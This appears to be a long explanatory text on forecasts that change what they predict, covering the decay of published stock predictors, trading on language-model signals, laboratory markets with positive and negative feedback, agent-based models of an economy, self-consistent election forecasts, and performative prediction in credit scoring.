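Gathering information also costs money. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if prices reflected all available information, investors could not recover the expense of research and would stop doing it. Prices would then no longer reflect all the information, so some gain must remain to pay for the research. A fund that spends $5 million a year on analysis and invests $500 million needs an extra return of 1% to break even. A published study provides part of this analysis almost free, so traders can afford to pursue smaller gains.

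### Forecasts that destroy their own accuracy

*Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (Timmermann and Granger, 2002) uses this reasoning to describe a general limit on forecasting. Forecasters constantly search for patterns to trade on, so a stable pattern is unlikely to last. Once many investors have found it, their trading eliminates it. Here the forecasters' own success causes the structural break. A public method could keep working only if its forecasts remained true after everyone had traded on them.

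Under Timmermann and Granger's definition, an efficient market can contain predictable patterns, but only for limited periods. Efficiency also depends on the forecasting methods, data and trading technology available at the time. If a modern neural network can predict stock returns from the 1970s, that does not make the 1970s market inefficient, because no trader then had such a network.

One response is to look for patterns that last only a short time. Pesaran, in *Predictability of Asset Returns and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, suggests that they might occur in periods of euphoria or gloom. A market can be efficient even if many investors are irrational, as long as their errors are mostly unrelated, but in these periods the errors may become related.

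The difficulty is finding a pattern before it ends. Researchers measure a portfolio's performance by its Sharpe ratio S, the average yearly return divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. After n years the average return is S√n standard errors above zero. The usual test for ruling out luck requires two standard errors, so it takes

n = (2/S)²

years. This is 4 years for a ratio of 1 and 16 years for a ratio of 0.5. The median predictor among larger companies had a ratio of 0.11 after 2005, so it would need more than 300 years. A forecaster can accept weaker evidence, but will then mistake luck for a pattern more often. Even under the usual test, about 23 out of 1,000 useless predictors will pass.

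Switching between models avoids relying on any single pattern. McLean and Pontiff found some support for switching, since predictors that had done well over the past month or year tended to keep doing well. Chen and colleagues tested a slow version, ranking their 29,000 strategies each June by average return over the previous 30 years and then measuring returns over the next year. The lowest-ranked fifth had lost 0.59% a month and went on to lose 0.49% a month. An investor could have profited by reversing these strategies, at least before trading costs. When larger companies were given more weight, less than half of the past return remained. Results were also much weaker after 2004.

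Combining many predictors has the same problem. Chen and Welch cite estimates that up to 2005 these combinations earned 2.5% to 3.8% a month before costs, but since then have earned only 0% to 0.2% a month after costs. They add that some studies report better results from machine learning and from shifting money between predictors over time.

Picking the predictors that still seem to work is not enough, because they may only have been lucky. If all predictors were useless, luck would give their t-statistics (average returns divided by their standard errors) a variance of about 1. Chen and Welch found a variance of 1.09 among larger companies after 2005, so luck accounts for 1/1.09, or 92%, of the variance. After adjusting for this, they lowered their estimate of the best predictor's return from 0.66% a month to 0.06%.

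Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, tested whether the decay could be forecast for 72 predictors. Year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how much their Sharpe ratios fell, and the fall was 5 percentage points larger for each later year. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or dependence on a few extreme observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit the predictor added almost nothing, which fits poorly with the learning explanation, although publication year may partly capture faster learning. More than half of the variation remained unexplained. The trend in publication years cannot continue for long, since another 20 years of it would imply that Sharpe ratios fall by more than 100%.

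A cruder method is to forecast that every predictor will lose 58% of its return, the average loss in McLean and Pontiff's study. Applying this to Chen and Welch's median return of 0.48% a month gives 0.20%, close to the actual 0.19%. For larger companies it gives 0.11%, compared with an actual 0.07%. The two studies share many predictors and several years of data, so this is not an independent test, but it suggests that the decay of earlier predictors is a more useful guide to a new predictor's returns than its own unadjusted record.

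### Trading on language models' predictions

Language models have given many investors a new forecasting method at about the same time. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company, then bought the stocks with good news and sold short those with bad news. All the headlines were from after the model's training data ended. The strategy earned 0.34% a day before trading costs, but its performance declined steadily, according to the October 2025 version of the study.

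| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that the spread of language models made prices more efficient. But more than half of the decline had already occurred by 2022, and the spread of ChatGPT cannot explain that part because OpenAI did not release it until the end of November that year. The first figure also covers only three months, so its standard error is about 2.

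Other strategies show similar declines with equally uncertain causes. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tested a forecasting model trained on many kinds of time series and retrained it every week on the latest 12 months of data. The retraining did not stop the model's risk-adjusted returns from falling steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. Returns did not drop suddenly when its developers released the model to the public.

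In *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues used language models to extract the part of company news that investors could not have predicted from the company's known characteristics. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports that the five-year Sharpe ratio of their strategy fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, when suitable models became widely available. Didisheim and colleagues attribute the decline to more investors using the same kind of information. But they find that this part of the news still predicts returns up to 18 months ahead, so traders have not fully exploited it.

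ChatGPT outages provide better evidence that language models affect prices. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave six leading models the same headlines from 2023 and 2024. Most, and perhaps all, of the information in the models' average opinion reached prices on the first trading day. Stocks on which the models disagreed tended to do worse over the rest of the week, but this effect was 67% weaker during ChatGPT outages. That suggests investors were trading on the models' answers, though it does not show that profits shrink as more investors do so.

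Some investors still profit. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points a year more than those that did not. Smaller and younger hedge funds had no significant gains, nor did other kinds of funds. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) tested language models in live markets and found that they could beat the market, but that simple questions to a chatbot produced recommendations only slightly better than chance. Easily copied uses of a model may therefore lose their value while funds with specialist staff continue to profit.

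*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) varied the share of language-model traders in a simulated market for a single asset. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price moved steadily closer to the asset's true value, leaving less mispricing to exploit. This happened with all three models tested. In real markets, however, language models compete with professional investors, who have already removed much of the mispricing.

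## Laboratory markets driven by the participants' own forecasts

A stock predictor becomes less profitable as more investors use it, and some forecasts become wrong as soon as everyone believes them. The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated the second effect in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). In his example, 100 people decide each Thursday, without consulting each other, whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. They enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 come, so they go if they expect fewer than 60 and otherwise stay at home. They know only how many people came in past weeks.

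If everyone expects 35 people, all 100 come, and if everyone expects 80, nobody does. Persistence, the forecast that attendance will match last week's, does especially badly. If 35 people came last week and everyone forecasts this way, attendance goes to 100, then 0, then 100 again. The forecast is wrong by 65 in the first week and by 100 in every later week.

### Why attendance settles near 60

Arthur simulated the bar on a computer. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules and gave each simulated person a random selection of them, such as 6 or 12. If attendance over the past five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, persistence gives a forecast of 35, a two-week cycle gives 22, and a five-week cycle gives 76. Each person tracks how accurate all their rules have been and acts on the best one. In the terms used earlier, the forecasting rules are response rules, and the habit of switching to the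 most accurate one is a learning rule.

Average attendance always converged to 60. Suppose 70 people expect a crowd for some time, so only 30 come. The rules that predicted about 30 now have the best record, so people switch to them and attendance rises. When too many people come, the same process works in reverse. In the long run, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 visitors and 60% predicted fewer, but the particular rules in use kept changing. Regular cycles disappeared because people who expected a busy week stayed home.

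An outside forecaster can therefore predict the average without knowing what any one person will do. If each person attended with probability 0.6, independently of the others, attendance would vary around 60 with a standard deviation of about 5. A constant forecast of 60 would then have a typical error of 5, and a persistence forecast would have a typical error of 7.

The result depends on people having varied rules. If every rule predicted fewer than 60 visitors, all 100 people would come every week. Arthur did not prove that attendance must average 60, and his simulated people could not invent new rules. He expected that more intelligent rules would make no qualitative difference, but a later simulation with evolving rules showed no tendency to settle into an equilibrium.

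### Two markets that differ only in a sign

Economists can rarely observe what every trader in a real market expects. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) describes 13 artificial markets in which researchers could observe every participant's forecasts. Each market had six participants and ran for 50 periods. In each period, the participants forecast the price, and a computer then calculated it from the average of their forecasts. A perfect forecast earned 50 cents, and the payment fell as the error grew, reaching zero at an error of 7. Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not each other's forecasts. They knew whether higher forecasts would raise or lower the price, but not the formula used to calculate it.

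In six markets, higher forecasts lowered the price. This happens in farming, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and the larger harvest pushes the price down. With f for the average forecast and e for a small random disturbance, the price in these commodity markets was

price = (20/21) × (123 − f) + e

In the other seven, higher forecasts raised the price, as when investors buy a share because they expect it to rise. The price in these asset markets was

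price = (20/21) × (f + 3) + e

In both kinds of market, 60 is the self-consistent forecast: it comes true if everyone makes it. Suppose instead that everyone first forecasts 50 and then uses persistence. Without the random disturbance, the first two periods are as follows.

| | Forecast, period 1 | Price, period 1 | Forecast, period 2 | Price, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity market | 50.0 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 50.9 |
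| Asset market | 50.0 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

In the commodity market the forecasts are wrong by 19.5 and 18.6, and participants earn nothing. In the asset market they are wrong by only 0.5 each time, and participants earn almost the full 50 cents. Yet the two prices are equally far from 60 in each period. If everyone kept using persistence, both prices would take 48 periods to come within 1 of 60.

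Participants in the asset market have little reason to correct the price. Suppose one of them works out that the equilibrium is 60 and forecasts 60 in period 2, while the other five forecast 50.5. The price rises only to 52.4, so that participant misses by 7.6 and earns nothing.

### What the participants did

Prices in the commodity markets swung widely for about five periods and then settled near 60 in all six groups, apart from occasional disturbances when a participant made a mistake. None of the seven asset markets settled at 60, and in four of them the price swung strongly throughout. According to an earlier version of the study (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2006), prices were significantly closer to 60 in the commodity markets than in the asset markets in 44 of the 48 periods after the second.

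In the asset markets, participants soon made nearly identical forecasts, even though they could not see each other's. Forecasts in the commodity markets differed more at first because participants did better by disagreeing with the majority. When the others' forecasts are too high, the actual price is low, so the best response is a low forecast, which brings the average forecast back towards 60.

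A simple formula based on the last price, the participant's own last forecast, the number 60 and the latest price change described the forecasts of 40 of the 78 participants. In the commodity markets, most of these participants forecast a price between the last price and 60. In the asset markets, most ignored 60 and extended the latest change. Each habit suited its market, because extending price changes is much more destabilizing in the commodity market. If everyone there added just 3% of the latest change to the last price, the price swings would grow instead of dying out. In the asset market, the swings would grow only if everyone added more than 105%.

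Extrapolation therefore failed at different times in the two kinds of market. In the commodity markets it failed at the start, before people had learned how the price responded. Once the price had settled, persistence had a typical error of only about 0.7 from the random disturbances alone. In the asset markets the participants' own extrapolation kept the trend going, so extending the trend was accurate until the price turned.

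### A model of people who switch rules

Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, tried to explain why asset markets with identical rules behaved so differently. They used 20 sessions from two other experiments. Each session again had six participants, but this time they had to forecast two periods ahead. Participants knew the interest rate and the average dividend, so they could calculate what the asset was worth. In most sessions this was 60, the average dividend of 3 divided by the interest rate of 0.05.

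In seven sessions with the same set-up, the price sometimes converged slowly, sometimes swung steadily and sometimes swung less and less. In six more sessions, participants could forecast prices of up to 1,000, and long bubbles were typical. In one session, the price rose for more than 25 periods to nearly 1,000, then collapsed almost to zero.

The model contains four forecasting rules that resemble those of actual participants. The table gives each rule's forecast when the last two prices were 50 and 54, the rule's own previous forecast was 50, and the average of all past prices was 52.

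| Rule | Formula | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 0.65 × last price + 0.35 × previous forecast | 52.6 |
| Weak trend | last price + 0.4 × latest change | 55.6 |
| Strong trend | last price + 1.3 × latest change | 59.2 |
| Anchored trend | midpoint of last price and average price + latest change | 57.0 |

The smoothing rule is exponential smoothing with an α of 0.65. People move between the rules according to a score U, which is updated after each price:

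U(new) = −(latest error)² + η × U(old)

share(new) = δ × share(old) + (1−δ) × e^(βU) / (sum of e^(βU) over all four rules)

The parameter η sets how long people remember old errors, δ is the fraction who keep their rule without reconsidering, and β sets how strongly the others respond to differences in accuracy. Anufriev and Hommes mostly used η = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and β = 0.4. Suppose half the participants use one rule and half use another, and the rules' latest errors were 1 and 2. If people ignore earlier errors, 77% of those who reconsider choose the more accurate rule. But only a tenth reconsider, so that rule's share rises from 50% to just 53%.

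The rules also affect the price, so they can be self-confirming. When many people use smoothing, the price becomes stable and smoothing forecasts it well. The strong trend rule can also succeed when many people use it, because their forecasts create the trend it predicts. In the bubble described above, the strong trend rule's share in the model was more than 90% until forecasts reached the upper limit and the trend could not continue. Its users then switched to the anchored trend rule. Small differences at the start can therefore send otherwise identical markets in different directions.

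### Testing the switching model

Anufriev and Hommes fitted the model's three parameters to 40 periods at a time and forecast the next two. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a standard statistical model that uses the previous two prices. The table gives typical errors in four of the sessions, based on only seven forecasts at each horizon.

| Session | Switching, 1 ahead | Statistical, 1 ahead | Switching, 2 ahead | Statistical, 2 ahead |
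|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow convergence | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Steady swings | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Shrinking swings | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Bubble and crash | 48 | 109 | 69 | 219 |

Across all 20 sessions and both horizons, the statistical model beat both the fitted switching model and the fixed-parameter version in only 5 of 40 comparisons. Rational expectations, the assumption that everyone forecasts the asset's true value, did much worse. It gave the largest errors in every session in one-step forecasts on the data used for fitting. Assuming that everyone used persistence worked slightly better than the fixed-parameter switching model when the price was converging, but much worse when it was swinging.

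The test favoured the switching model in two ways. The model contained the formula that turns forecasts into prices, which a forecaster in a real market would not have. Its four rules also came from earlier estimates of how participants behaved in 14 of the 20 sessions, including the periods that Anufriev and Hommes later held back. The other six sessions, which had a wider forecasting range, are a fairer test because the rules did not come from them. The statistical model won 3 of 12 comparisons in those sessions.

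The advantage was also less reliable further ahead. In the session with steady swings, the switching model predicted the turns at the wrong times, and its error five periods ahead was 3.2, compared with 0.2 for the statistical model. The switching model can reproduce each of the three price patterns over 50 periods, but only if the modeller chooses suitable starting shares for the four rules. A forecaster would not know those shares before the market opened.

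Another weakness is that the groups are small. With six participants, each forecast makes up a sixth of the average. In one session a participant entered 5.25, probably meaning 55.25, and the price suddenly fell. Under the simple asset market formula, an error of 50 in one forecast moves the price by about 8 in a group of six but by only 0.5 in a group of 100. One eccentric participant might therefore cause a bubble in a small group, but large bubbles also formed when researchers later ran markets with about 100 people.

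Laboratory markets are also artificially simple. Participants only forecast, while a computer does all the trading, and nobody can leave the market or bring in outside news. Most real markets contain both kinds of feedback. A high expected price for copper, for example, encourages mining companies to expand and speculators to buy. The experiments identify two mechanisms but do not show which is stronger in a particular market.

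### Simulating a whole economy

Economists also build agent-based models of whole economies, in which people and firms follow simple rules. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates Austria's economy with millions of people and firms in 64 industries. Households earn wages or benefits and are more likely to seek out sellers that are larger or charge less. Firms set prices and production according to the demand they expect, and banks limit how much firms can borrow.

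Everyone in the model forecasts economic output and inflation with the same kind of rule:

forecast = a + b × last value

They re-estimate a and b as new figures arrive. To make a forecast, Poledna and colleagues set the model to match the Austrian economy in a particular quarter, then ran it forward many times with different random shocks.

The usual objection to such models is that they have too many free parameters. Once modellers stop assuming that people are perfectly rational, they can choose among countless other rules, and with enough choices they can match almost any past pattern. For years, modellers mainly tested their simulations by checking for general features of real economies, such as booms and recessions. This test is weak because many different models can pass it.

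Poledna and colleagues responded by taking most of their parameters directly from the census, national accounts and business statistics, or calculating them from accounting identities. They also tested the model's forecasts on later data, comparing its typical errors with those of several statistical models and a standard structural model in which people have rational expectations. They concluded that their model could compete with these in forecasting output, inflation, household consumption and investment. In an earlier version of the paper, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) had made the stronger claim that the model significantly outperformed them in the long run.

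This is respectable but not a large improvement on extrapolation. Structural models with rational expectations have a poor forecasting record, and some of the rival statistical models only extrapolate. In one of the three comparisons, Poledna and colleagues also gave the model the path of exports, imports and government spending, so those forecasts were conditional, like the experience curves tested with actual production. The simulated Austrians also extrapolate, because the estimated b is close to 1 and their forecasts are therefore close to persistence. This makes it hard to say how much of the model's accuracy comes from its millions of agents.

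Out-of-sample tests answer part of the objection about parameters, but they provide less evidence about whether the rules would survive a new policy. The simulated people revise their forecasts of growth and inflation, but their rules for spending and setting prices stay fixed, so Lucas's criticism applies to those rules. The model's main practical advantage is its detail, since it can forecast each industry separately. Poledna and colleagues used it to project Austria's recovery from the COVID-19 lockdowns.

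Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) adds a housing market, among other features, and cites several agent-based models whose forecasts have matched or beaten those of standard models.

### Language models in the participants' place

Laboratory experiments are expensive, and modellers need to know how people behave in many more situations than anyone has tested. If language models behaved like human participants, researchers could run these experiments cheaply and use the results in larger simulations.

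*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) repeated Heemeijer and colleagues' experiment, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead of people. Six copies of a model forecast the price for 50 periods, with almost the same instructions and price formulas as in the human experiment. Every copy received the full history of prices and its own forecasts. The researchers varied how much of its earlier reasoning each copy also received and how random its answers were.

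The language models reproduced the main difference between the markets when they had the reasoning from at least three earlier periods and their answers were highly variable. Prices in the commodity market swung but quickly settled at 60, while prices in the asset market approached 60 more slowly. The forecasts were not fully rational in either market.

The resemblance was only partial. The copies of a model used less varied strategies than people did, which matters because both Arthur's bar and the switching model depend on a mixture of rules. In the asset market, the models converged slowly, whereas none of the seven human groups settled at 60. A simulation built on these models could therefore underestimate how long a price stays away from its equilibrium. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the original experiment. The tests date from spring 2024, and the much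 stronger models available in late 2026 may behave differently.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) puts language models in a harder setting, based on the experiment in which human participants drove the price towards 1,000. A language model can easily calculate that the asset is worth 60 by dividing the dividend by the interest rate, but a bubble can still form because a participant who forecasts 60 while the other five follow a rising price earns nothing. To stand in for people here, language models would have to reproduce both the long climb in price and the crash.

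## Election forecasts and credit scores that people respond to

In the laboratory markets, the participants made the forecasts that moved the price. In an election, a single pollster can publish a forecast that millions of people read before they vote. Some may then vote for the likely winner, while others may stay home because the result looks certain. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's reaction to it makes it come true, and self-defeating if the reaction makes it wrong.

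Elections are a simple setting for asking whether a public forecast can be right when people respond to it. Credit scores are better for studying how a forecaster might find such a forecast, because a bank scores thousands of applicants, sees who repays and regularly updates its model.

### Why a public forecast can be right

In a 1928 book, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that business forecasting, as then practiced, was inherently impossible. He also thought the economy was too complex for the regular patterns that the Harvard Economic Service looked for, according to *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019). The book contains an early statement of a circular problem. People who read a forecast change their plans, so the forecaster has to allow for their reaction. But people will react differently to the corrected forecast,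 so the forecaster has to correct it again.

Two papers from 1954 showed that these corrections can come to an end. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a commodity market in which suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises the argument. Let P be the published forecast and p the outcome, and let the function R describe how people react:

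p = R(P)

A self-consistent forecast is a value of P for which R(P) = P. At least one exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a vote share stays between 0 and 1, and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a very small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

For a single number, the proof is short. The outcome R(P) cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the difference R(P) − P is at least zero when P is 0 and at most zero when P is 1. If R has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some P from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true if published. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several variables.

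Suppose that a candidate would win 52% of the vote after a forecast of 50%, and that each extra point in the forecast costs her 0.2 points because some supporters stay at home:

vote share = 0.52 − 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

Suppose a candidate would get 0.52 of the vote if the published forecast were 0.5, and each extra point in the forecast lowers her share by 0.2 points. Her share is then 0.62 minus 0.2 times the forecast. If the pollster publishes 0.52, she gets 0.516. Publishing 0.516 would give 0.5168, and publishing 0.5168 would give 0.51664. The forecast equals the vote share at 0.62/1.2, or about 0.517, so a pollster who publishes that number will be right. If each extra point raised her share by 0.2 points instead, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.525.

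If the vote doesn't change continuously with the published forecast, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose the candidate's supporters become complacent when the forecast exceeds 51%. She gets 52% of the vote after any forecast of 51% or less, and 50% after any higher forecast. Every forecast up to 51% is therefore too low, and every higher one is too high. The pollster can do no better than publish 51% and miss by one point.

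Real voters are unlikely to react all at once. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 50.5% and 51.5%, her vote falls steadily from 52% to 50% as the forecast rises through that range, and a forecast of 51% comes true. But a pollster who starts at 51.1% and always publishes the previous result as the next forecast would never reach 51%. The results would be 50.8%, 51.4% and 50.2%, then alternate between 52% and 50% forever.

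### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private (secret) forecast. Palacio-Vera objects that a public forecaster needs much more information. The forecaster must know the whole function R, including how much people believe the forecast. If voters in the first example believed it only half as much, the reaction would be 0.1 and the self-consistent forecast would be 51.8% instead of 51.7%, a small difference because the reaction is weak.

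In Palacio-Vera's own model, people also learn from their errors. Some are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. Others are "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even when forecasters don't know how far people believe them. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because people use the announcement to coordinate. In that case, the forecaster's main problem is getting people to believe the forecast.

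*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies probability forecasts in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. It finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result therefore refutes the claim that public forecasts must always fail, but it does not guarantee that a correct one exists in every economy.

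### How voters respond to polls

*How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* distinguishes two effects that polls could have on voters: a bandwagon effect, in which a party that gains in the polls attracts more support, and an underdog effect, in which a losing party attracts sympathy votes. In a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind. Those who often talked to others about their vote were especially sensitive to the polls.

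That result suggests a bandwagon effect, but researchers still dispute whether early leaders usually extend their lead or lose part of it, according to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*. The answer may depend on the country and on whether voters see opinion polls or actual results from places that voted earlier.

Besco's experiment measures which candidate people support, but the complacent supporters in the example change only whether they vote. A forecast could change the result through turnout without changing anyone's preference, so experiments on vote choice cannot determine how large R is. The effect would also be hard to see in a single close election. When the forecast is 52%, a reaction of 0.2 changes the outcome by only 0.4 points, while random sampling alone gives a poll of 1,000 people a standard error of about 1.6 points. When the forecast is 60%, the same reaction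 would lower the candidate's share by 2 points.

### Credit scores and Goodhart's law

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language. Saying "I apologise", for example, performs an act rather than merely describing one.

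Applicants can also respond to the score itself. If they learn that it depends on how many credit lines they have open, they may close some without becoming any more likely to repay. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

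Goodhart's law covers only part of the problem, because a prediction can change an outcome even if nobody tries to manipulate it. When a navigation system recommends the fastest road to everyone leaving a concert, the road may become so congested that it is no longer the fastest, even though the drivers were only trying to get home.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Let θ stand for the numbers that define a prediction model, such as the weight a credit score gives to income. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that the bank observes once it uses the model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a single case z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

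PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

Here θ affects both the predictions and the data. In ordinary training, the data stay fixed while the bank looks for the best θ.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. If a bank retrains a stable model on that data, it gets the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data its own use produces.

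A simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the two can differ. If the forecast chance of heads is 50%, the coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average penalty |
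|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is correct. The optimal forecast is about 7 points too high, but it has the lowest penalty because it makes heads more likely, which makes the result easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about the average penalty therefore has a reason to publish a wrong number.

### When retraining works

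Banks usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. Suppose a bank predicts how many of every 100 borrowers will default and charges higher interest when the prediction is higher, and the average number of defaults is 10 plus half the prediction. The bank starts with a prediction of 0, sees 10 defaults and predicts 10 next time. It then sees 15, predicts 15 and sees 17.5. The predictions approach 20, which is self-consistent because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Retraining here is a persistence forecast, since under a squared penalty the best single prediction is the average of the latest outcomes.

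The table shows the prediction after each round of retraining for three strengths of reaction. The number of defaults cannot exceed 100.

| Rise in defaults for each extra predicted default | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 25 | 47.5 | 81.3 | 100 |

When the reaction is one for one or stronger, the predictions rise until every borrower defaults. A prediction of 100 then comes true, so a self-consistent forecast exists, as the 1954 argument requires. But that outcome is disastrous for the bank. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a similar example without an upper limit. In that example, a one-for-one reaction leaves no stable prediction, and a stronger reaction sends the predictions to infinity unless they start exactly at the stable point.

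Their general condition for retraining to converge on a single stable model is

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss around the best model. When the loss curves more sharply, the best model shifts less as the data change. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition requires the data to move by less than one unit when the parameters change by one unit.

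Under similar assumptions, every stable model lies close to every optimal one. The maximum distance between them is proportional to ε, so if people react only weakly, a bank that finds the stable model has found one close to the optimum.

A bank that knows how people react can reach the stable prediction much sooner. In the first row of the table, raising the prediction from 0 to 10 raised defaults from 10 to 15. Defaults therefore rise by 0.5 times the increase in the prediction, and the stable prediction is 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20. This calculation assumes that nothing else changed between the two rounds. If a recession began in that time, the bank would mistake its effect for a reaction to the prediction.

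The theory of Perdomo and colleagues similarly assumes that D does not change over time, so using the same model in two different years must produce the same distribution of data. Applicants may adapt to a score, but always in the same way. In the terms used for the drivers, they have a fixed response rule and no learning rule. If applicants gradually discover better ways to improve their scores, D changes and the guarantee no longer holds.

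### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of the ten features in their records: the share of available credit they used, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against a penalty for making changes. Their best response was to change each of the three features by −ε times its weight in the model. For instance, if a feature had a weight of 0.5 and ε was 2, every applicant would lower that feature by one standard deviation. These changes did not affect whether an applicant defaulted.

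Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when ε was large. The theoretical condition for settling was stricter than necessary. A method that needs less computation, making one small adjustment to the model per round, also settled for small values of ε, even though none of the values tested met the theory's condition for that method.

The experiment used real records but simulated the applicants' reactions. All the simulated applicants knew the model and moved each feature by the same amount, so their order did not change. Real applicants differ in what they know and what they are able to change. The simulation also leaves out the effect of interest rates on default because it keeps the outcomes fixed.

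Later work has not filled this gap. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) uses the same credit data and again simulates the applicants' behaviour. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers outcomes that depend only partly on the prediction, which is more realistic, but its credit experiment is also a simulation. These studies show what happens for a given strength of reaction, but not how strongly applicants react at any real bank, which a bank would need to know before relying on retraining.

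### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by making a conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with an epidemic. Authorities order social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single probability is correct, because any forecast above 50% leads to few infections and any other forecast is followed by many. But the forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it, and the authorities can use both predictions to decide whether to order it.

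Conditional forecasts also help when more than one forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a bank charges a high interest rate if it predicts a default risk above 15%, and a low rate otherwise. The borrower's true risk is 10% at the low rate and 20% at the high one. Predictions of 10% and 20% would both come true, so checking the bank's accuracy would find no fault with either. Forecasting the risk at each rate shows the bank that charging the high rate raises the risk from 10% to 20%.

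The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues then call the target "forecast-invariant", meaning that once the action is fixed, publishing a different forecast doesn't change the outcome. In the epidemic, this condition fails if an alarming forecast also makes people stay at home without an order. The number of infections without official distancing then still depends on the forecast.

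Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecaster knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the conditions block every path from the forecast to the outcome. If a path is left open, a correct forecast may still exist, as it does for an election in which voters' reaction is a continuous function of the forecast. The forecaster could add the public's voluntary caution to the conditions, but would then have to predict the outcome for every combination of caution and policy.

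Conditioning a credit score on the interest rate accounts for the rate's effect on default, but not for applicants who change their financial records to improve their scores. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this second problem harder.

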